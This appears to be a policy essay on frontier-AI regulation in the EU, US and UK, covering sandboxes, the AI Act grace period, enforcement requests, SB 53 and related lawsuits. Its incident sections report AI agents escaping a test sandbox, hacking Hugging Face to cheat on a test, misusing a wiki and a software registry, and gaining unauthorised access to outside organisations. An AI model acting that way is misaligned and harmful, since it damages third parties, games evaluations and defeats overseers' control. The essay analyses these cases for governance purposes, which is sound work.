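Governments usually promote sandboxes as a way to reduce legal uncertainty. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that regulators and firms need some uncertainty to learn from sandboxes.

Suppose a small company is building a recruitment tool, and the law requires the tool to be sufficiently robust but doesn't specify a score. The company proposes a way to measure robustness, and the authority explains what else it would want to see. The company changes the tool or the measurement, and after several rounds they agree on a provisional meaning of "robust". Their exit report can inform other authorities and eventually the European Commission, which can adapt the rules. If standard-setters had fixed every metric and threshold beforehand, the company and the authority would have had no meaning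 to work out, and the standard might not have suited the next kind of AI system.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want the uncertainty to be bounded and temporary. They still treat legal certainty as the long-term aim, and they reject using their argument to justify leaving requirements vague on purpose.

Their case is mostly conceptual. They cite workshops in which companies and other participants tried to turn the Act's requirements into working practices. In one, on human oversight, participants found the vagueness a problem but liked the flexibility it gave them. Nobody compared what people learned under vaguer and clearer rules, and a regulator cannot tell from the phrase "within reasonable bounds" how much uncertainty is too much.

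The claim holds in a narrow sense, because nobody can discover what a rule should mean if its meaning is already settled. But the uncertainty that makes a test useful can be about facts rather than the law. Firms in the FCA's sandbox find out whether customers want a product and how a technology behaves in the market, and they could learn both under perfectly clear rules. Similarly, researchers in a drug trial know the rules for running the trial but don't know whether the drug works.

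Clear rules can make a test more informative. If the law sets a maximum error rate, a test may show that the limit is too strict or too lenient. Without a limit, the company and the authority may accept whatever rate the product achieves. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues acknowledge that companies often know more about the technology than officials do and can use that advantage to weaken the rules.

The AI Act leaves the meaning of some requirements open but makes the penalty predictable for firms in a sandbox. A company that fears a fine has a reason to hide a failed test, so regulators will probably learn more about a vague rule if firms know how it will be enforced. The argument for legal uncertainty therefore does not justify keeping firms guessing about whether regulators will punish them.

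Once several national sandboxes are running, researchers could test the claim by giving the same AI system to different authorities, some with a detailed standard and some without, and comparing the defects each one finds.

### When harm can spread beyond the test

Financial sandboxes limit harm mainly by limiting the number of customers. If 200 people use a faulty savings app for six months, the firm can work out what they lost and repay them. This works if the harm falls on the people in the test, shows up before the test ends, and can be compensated with money.

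Some uses of AI in finance already fall outside these limits. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when the agents might behave alike and worsen a crisis. A small test of one firm's agent could not reveal this danger, which comes from many agents trading at once.

Frontier models could cause harm much further from the test. If a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, one user in a small live trial could attack computers anywhere in the world. The authority could suspend the trial, but that would not undo the attack or recover any copied model weights. Holding the developer liable would be a poor substitute for prevention, because the damage might exceed what the developer could pay and victims might never trace it to the trial.

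A regulator could adapt the sandbox by excluding the public. Vetted testers would examine the model on isolated computers, following a plan that listed the dangerous abilities to look for and the results that would stop the work. The regulator could still provide a case officer, protect the developer from fines for problems it disclosed honestly, and write an exit report. But this design would lose the evidence from real customers, and a model that seems safe to a few dozen testers may not be safe once millions of people can try to misuse it.

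The regulator would also need to stop people from treating admission as proof of safety. Investors appear to have rewarded financial start-ups before their tests finished, and a frontier developer would have even more to gain from the same mistake. The regulator could reduce that risk by keeping admissions confidential and publishing only the results of completed tests.

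## Grace periods: how the EU moved from leniency to enforcement

A company in an AI Act sandbox is safe from fines only while it follows the test plan it agreed with the authority. Providers of general-purpose models got broader protection, because the Commission had no power to fine any of them for a year after their duties began. The AI Office made further promises to companies that cooperated.

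Announced leniency is a regulator's promise to enforce a rule gently or not at all for a time. Unlike silence, it is addressed to either every firm under the rule or every firm that meets some condition. It usually has an end date, so firms know when they will again risk punishment. It also confirms that the rule exists, so a company that ignores its duties during a grace period is still breaking the law and can't say later that it thought the practice was permitted.

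### A year of duties without fines

From 2 August 2025, a company that placed a new general-purpose model on the EU market had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", also had to assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model may belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

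Until the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, as Lawfare notes, the AI Office could only engage with providers informally.

A model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 does not have to comply until 2 August 2027. A company that released one model in July 2025 and a slightly better one in September therefore got two years to document the first, but had to document the second by the time it was released. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that providers work out which of their models the AI Office can already act on and keep a record of their reasoning.

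The legislature set the year without fines and the Commission could not cut it short, which made it more dependable than most leniency. It was also unconditional, so a provider that did nothing that year was as safe from a Commission fine as one that prepared.

### What the AI Office promised

The AI Office also made its own promise to companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people and organisations took part. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began, so few companies could have implemented all of it in time.

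In a set of questions and answers about the Code, the European Commission said that during the first year, the AI Office would presume that signatories that did not implement everything at once were acting in good faith, and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". From August 2026, however, the Commission would enforce all the obligations with fines.

A second set of answers, on how to sign the Code, is more guarded. The European Commission says there of signatories that the AI Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments", and it makes no promise about breaches of the Act itself. The word "necessarily" probably makes this version too conditional for an EU court to protect a company that relied on it, so a company that wanted to rely on the promise would have been wise to save a copy of the first page.

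The AI Office could not have fined anyone that year, so even the firmer promise protected companies less than it seems. It would matter most if the Commission later fined a company for a breach that began in 2025 and continued after August 2026, because the company could argue that the first year should not count against it. The promise could not stop a copyright owner from suing in a national court.

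Signing would have a more practical benefit after the grace period, because the Commission said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories followed the Code. They would therefore know roughly what officials would check.

Companies that did not sign the Code had to show by other adequate means that they complied. The Commission expected them to report their measures and explain why these were sufficient, for instance in a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about what they were doing.

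Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, lawyers at William Fry, questioned how voluntary the GPAI Code of Practice was. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports their view that signatories had a protected grace period until August 2026. They were right that companies faced pressure to sign, but during that year the Commission had no more power to fine companies that refused than those that signed.

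### Who signed

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google followed, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals or demands that exposed trade secrets "could chill European model development and deployment", according to Reuters' *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns*. Anthropic had not stated a position when OpenAI announced its decision, but it signed too. The European Commission lists all three among the 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

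xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It has to prove that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright in some other way.

Meta rejected the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission responds to the complaint that the Code exceeds the Act by saying that the Code imposes no obligations. This is legally correct but doesn't fully address Kaplan's point. If officials judge even companies that rejected the Code against it, as the suggested gap analysis implies, they could still come to expect measures that go beyond the Act.

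Meta was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026, but it worked with the AI Office on other matters. Before separate rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect that August, Meta and Google said they would adopt and develop tools for transparency and watermarking, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). OpenAI said it was publishing summaries of its training data, and Microsoft described changes to its internal governance and risk management. These are the companies' own accounts, and OpenAI's summaries may not be informative.

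Signatories can withdraw at any time, and for the first year they faced no penalty for falling behind. Whether a company signed is therefore weak evidence of whether it prepared.

### The high-risk rules

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that schools, border authorities or employers use to make decisions about people, and AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later.

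In the summer of 2025, several European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that July that the Commission had declined. In November the Commission itself proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, and EU lawmakers agreed to it in 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
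|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models launched before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in areas such as education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

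Postponing a rule is different from announcing leniency in enforcing it. The duties on general-purpose models already applied in 2025, so a company that ignored them broke the law, even though it didn't risk a fine. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so ignoring them today isn't a violation.

There were practical reasons for the delay. In June 2026, less than two months before the original deadline, the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for deciding which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. National governments were also late. Only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

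Massa, Grech and Scicluna, lawyers at WH Partners, tell companies not to treat the postponement as a relaxation of the rules. This is sound as a matter of law, since the duties will still take effect. But companies also had to decide how far to trust the next date, and they had seen the Commission firmly refuse a postponement, then change its position about four months later.

Seeing one deadline postponed may not be enough to make a company wait for another postponement. Suppose a company can prepare for a deadline now or wait. If the deadline moves, waiting saves it €1 million, because it can use the finished guidelines and spend the money later. If the deadline holds, waiting costs it an extra €4 million in rushed work, fines and lost sales. The company gains by waiting only if it thinks the chance of a postponement is above 80%. Seeing one deadline move might raise its estimate only from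 20% to 60%.

Now suppose enforcement is weak, so being late costs the company only €1 million. Waiting then costs less on average whenever the chance of a postponement is above 50%, so the same rise in the company's estimate, from 20% to 60%, is enough to make it stop preparing. The figures are invented, but they show why a postponement does the most damage where firms already doubt that anyone will enforce the rule.

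The EU moved the deadlines that depended on unfinished guidelines, late technical standards and 27 national governments. It kept the date for general-purpose models, where the Code was ready and one office in Brussels was in charge. Companies could therefore conclude that, to predict whether the next deadline will hold, they should give more weight to whether its enforcers are ready than to what officials say about it.

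### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission gained its powers, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did it to cheat on the test.

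Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) records that OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Benifei's complaint may have been about whether the notification came before the blog post, since a regulator that learns of an incident when the public does has no head start in dealing with it.

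OpenAI made its report when the Commission could not have punished it for staying silent. This is some evidence that companies met their duties without the threat of a fine. It isn't strong evidence, because Hugging Face, a victim, could have spoken publicly, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping the matter quiet.

The incident also showed how little agreement there was about what companies have to report. Herbosch concludes that the July break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that officials in California said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. It adds that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation even when a company does report.

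On 31 July, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The grace period ended two days later. Stan reported that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU. The date of 29 August given in some accounts can't be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests in an interview published on 26 August (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said the Commission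 had used its new powers for the first time that week. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that the Commission confirmed the requests again at its midday press briefing on 1 September.

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, including how they secure their buildings. The AI Office also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor how a model is used after release.

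The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the required form about their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

She did not name the recipients, but said that some providers of advanced models received no request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in the preceding months. A company could therefore avoid a formal request by talking to the AI Office during the grace period, much as companies that consulted Ireland's data protection authority early seem to have avoided inquiries.

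Mätzler reports that each letter was titled "Simple request for information". "Simple" means that the Commission cannot immediately fine a company for ignoring the request. It can, however, send a second, binding request and fine a company that still does not answer. Cornelißen adds that the Commission can also fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers, so a company that replies has to be careful from the start.

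### The warning in September

In early September, OpenAI admitted that its agents had used a German-language wiki, run from Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave his warning about recalls the same day.

Regnier also said, "The AI Act is fully enforced." This was an overstatement, since lawmakers had just postponed the high-risk rules, and the Commission had so far only asked questions about general-purpose models. A recall was several steps away. Cornelißen explains that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with a provider before it orders any measures. The provider can use that dialogue to offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

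A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about the RubyGems registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 18 September). The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

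Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv writes that it did not, but Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. The timing matters most because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face break-in promptly enough and that was apparently its worst incident. Companies often treat vague rules this way. The AI Office could have said where it thought the threshold was during a year of informal talks, but if it did, it did not make the answer public.

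Like the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency was looking at the models. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin in October that they had. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had written to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays these details and quotes Virkkunen saying that the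 Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps".

Both companies had signed the Code. Meta had not, and it faced no publicly known request about a safety incident. The Commission had said that companies outside the Code could expect more questions, but in the first months of enforcement, an incident seems to have attracted more attention than not having signed.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market, while OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test. If a court held that the Act did not cover such tests, the Commission's powers would be weakest during internal testing, when a developer knows least about what a new model can do.

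In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

Some observers wanted the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and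 urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

The second demand is more urgent. The Commission can threaten a recall in a press statement, but it would need to show what the model did and why the developer's safeguards were inadequate to order one and defend it in court. Its evaluation unit has 36 people and would struggle to produce that evidence for several companies at once. If the Commission escalated without the evidence and lost, companies would have reason to discount its next warning.

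### Preparation or delay

The best argument for the grace period is that it gave companies and officials time to get to know each other. Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach during the year "very cooperative". By August 2026, officials knew some providers well enough to leave them out of the first round of requests, and 21 companies had committed to a common set of measures. In any case, the AI Office would have had trouble enforcing the rules in August 2025, three weeks after the Code appeared.

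On training data, by contrast, the grace period led some companies to delay. Publishing a summary is one of the easiest duties in the Act, because the Commission provides the form. Yet a year after the duty began, Euractiv found that many developers had published only sketchy information or none, and the AI Office had to write to companies that had not even answered its informal questions.

The AI Office's 30 or more letters on copyright don't show how common non-cooperation was among providers, because the office chose the recipients partly for not cooperating. Measuring that would require knowing how many companies have duties under the Act. Many of the recipients may be small firms that did not realise they had any duties.

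The evidence on safety is even weaker. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face almost a year after the duty to reduce systemic risks began, and the AI Office found the company's voluntary documents insufficient. The break-in shows that OpenAI's precautions failed, but a company working hard to comply could also have missed an unknown flaw in someone else's software. It is also unclear whether fines would have helped, since OpenAI already had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an embarrassment.

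Better evidence exists, but most of it is in the companies' files. Under its new powers the AI Office can ask for it.

| Evidence | Suggests preparation | Suggests delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of risk assessments and security plans | Spread over the year | Bunched just before August 2026, or after a request arrived |
| Training-data summaries | Published when each new model was released | Published after the AI Office wrote |
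| Release decisions | The company postponed or changed a model after a poor test result | No test result ever changed a release |
| Incident reports | Filed before outsiders found the incident | Filed after researchers or journalists revealed it |
| Launch dates | No unusual pattern | A rush of launches just before 2 August 2025, to gain two more years |

Release decisions are the most informative item in the table because they are hard to fake. A company can write a risk assessment in a few weeks. The preparation that Mätzler says the AI Office expected is mostly similar work: checking which rules apply, drafting documents, appointing a representative, and signing the Code or following it another way. A company could do all of this without making a model any safer. Mätzler's own firm sells some of these services.

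Even complete documents may hide important choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing the Act using definitions that providers have partly written. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. It would also help officials judge how a company had prepared, because they could see whether it had changed its rule for when to stop testing after the duties began or had merely described its old practice in the Code's vocabulary.

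None of this would show what companies would have done without a grace period. Comparing signatories with Meta won't help much, because companies that expected to find compliance easy were more likely to sign. The cut-off for older models offers a fairer comparison. Models launched just before and just after 2 August 2025 are probably similar, and often come from the same developer, but the duties for the earlier ones don't begin until August 2027. If developers have documented and tested both groups equally well, the extra time made little difference. If they have left the older models until last, they are using it to delay. The AI Office could check now, with months left before that grace period also ends.

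## Postponed laws and unanswered questions in the United States and Britain

Developers in Europe can see from the AI Act when each part of it takes effect. Neither Britain nor the US federal government has a general AI statute, so frontier developers in both countries have to work from plans, requests and disputes about other laws.

### The August deadline in Trump's order

In May 2026 President Trump backed away from signing an order on frontier AI over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive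 Order* (2026) explains. The order sets no limit on how long only trusted partners have the model, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework and a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order's 30-day deadlines applied mostly to defending the government's own computers and imposed no requirements on developers.

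Three days before the August deadline, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary as open questions. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and said industry would hear about it the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House had met its deadline but would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The order hadn't required agencies to publish anything, so the lack of a public text doesn't mean they were late, but outsiders have only the official's word that they were on time.

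The framework's text was still secret in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it by then, while open-source developers largely had not. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to any company that may have to give the EU's AI Office access to the same model. Around the end of October, the White House's cyber office declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two had reached in September after a public-records lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing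 Framework*).

This ambiguity is deliberate, since the White House has a finished text, has shown it to some companies and has refused a direct request for it. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify withholding ordinary procedure, such as whom to contact or what happens after 30 days.

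A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but without the threshold it can't work out the answer in advance. Taking part also gives the developer no legal protection. According to the text on the White House website, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company that hands over its model for 30 days therefore has no promise that officials won't object to the release afterward.

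### Requests about particular models

Officials intervened in two releases before the framework was finished. In the second week of June the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the order would work. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

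Two think tanks from opposite sides of American politics reached the same conclusion about the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up an involuntary preapproval system, and cited both models as proof. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the August framework voluntary "in name only".

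An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory system without a statute, and that courts would block any attempt. This is probably right about a general licensing rule, but it is little help to a company that gives in. If OpenAI restricts its own release, there may be no formal order for a judge to strike down, and a company that wants federal contracts has reasons to avoid a dispute with the government. The ban on foreign users is different because export-control law could give the government a legal basis that it lacks for licensing models at home.

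The two interventions show that officials worry about hacking ability and foreign access, but not what would have satisfied them. Anthropic released a later version, Fable 5.2, to the general public in November, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Other developers can copy the safeguards, but they can't tell whether the safeguards, earlier talks with officials or a change of attitude in Washington made the release possible.

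### Britain's missing AI bill

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for new laws, the new government made a vaguer commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year and make developers' voluntary agreements on model testing legally binding.

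No bill appeared. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that it would wait until the next session of Parliament because Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill that also dealt with copyright. A few months earlier the paper had reported a less public reason, that ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration.

The next session opened on 13 May 2026 with AI legislation "conspicuously absent", according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that the government chose to address AI through reforms of particular sectors. A police bill will set rules for facial recognition, and the Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses in any sector test new products, including AI, in sandboxes.

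Ministers have long argued that existing regulators should supervise most uses of AI because they know their own sectors. That makes sense for a bank's chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but no sector regulator is responsible for how a developer builds and tests a general-purpose model. The approach therefore doesn't cover the companies Labour had singled out.

A frontier developer can reasonably infer that Britain won't impose such duties soon, but it has less reason to infer that the government no longer cares about testing. Kyle's description is still the best public guide to what a bill would contain, and a company that already gives British officials early access to its models would have little to change if Parliament made this compulsory. The dates given for the bill have been much less useful than the description of its contents, whereas the EU replaced one legal deadline with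 another when it postponed its high-risk rules.

### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AI safety statute, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a different safety bill (O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025)). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights from theft. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

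The developer decides what to promise in its framework, but must then keep those promises. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither state's attorney general can use these statutes to stop a release.

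This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to three weeks of outside testing can be found in violation if it stops after two, but a violation is much harder to prove if the commitment was only to "appropriate" testing. How the attorney general interprets vague promises therefore affects what developers will write next.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

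The question came up within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

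OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

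This reading makes some technical sense, because a model that soon loses track of a task has less opportunity to carry out a plan of its own. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is some evidence of autonomy, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level OpenAI had in mind.

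The group's better point was that even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that it was unclear. A developer shouldn't get the benefit of every doubt about a sentence it wrote, and courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. It is unknown whether a California judge would treat a safety framework the same way.

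The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has since announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. More than nine months without public action suggests that a quick fine is unlikely when a developer breaks a promise whose meaning is open to dispute and nobody gets hurt, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's reading was right.

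### From a letter to a lawsuit

The same office said far more after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 4 August several state attorneys general told OpenAI, in a letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation that month. At the end of September he served a subpoena and said that his office would continue to "more broadly monitor" the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

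*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. This was less than four months after the break-in. The European Commission was still sending questions, even though it had a statute written for AI.

The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during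 testing.

No court has ruled on these claims, but Bonta's complaint is clearer about what he expects than anything his office said about GPT-5.3-Codex. He expects a developer to secure the places where it tests dangerous models, watch the tests closely enough to notice an escape, and describe its precautions truthfully. He also expects answers to subpoenas. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that OpenAI responded to them with "a smattering of publicly available information" and blog posts.

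Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, so he is willing to use a company's promises against it without relying on SB 53. He had used other powers before. In October 2025, after an investigation into OpenAI's restructuring plan, he said he had secured concessions to ensure the company would prioritise safety (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). A developer that judged its risk in California only by enforcement of SB 53 would have missed both the accusation and the concessions.

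### The Federal Trade Commission's reopened order

Federal consumer protection moved in the other direction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In July 2025 the White House told it to review orders from the previous administration and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order that had banned Rytr from selling any service that generates reviews. Rytr's AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input.

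The FTC now considered that the original complaint against Rytr had not shown a violation of the law, and that a tool's potential for misuse was not enough to condemn it. For AI developers, this lowers the risk that the current FTC will blame them for what dishonest customers do. It gives them almost no guidance on frontier safety. The harm at Hugging Face, for example, came from an AI developer's own tests rather than from misuse by customers.

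The reversal also does not mean that AI companies are generally safe from the FTC. In September 2025 the same FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. This administration cancelled its predecessor's order, and the next can likewise return to the theory behind it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep suppliers that could endanger national security out of military systems. In their dispute over who sets limits on a model's use, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would accept no restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

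Two courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

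The designation shows that a developer may lose government business by insisting on limits that the military rejects. It isn't evidence that Claude is less safe than its rivals, and it doesn't establish how a company should test a model, though developers could easily draw the wrong lesson about safety from it. The court's reasoning is more troubling, because developers also need to influence their models after delivery to fix faults and block misuse.

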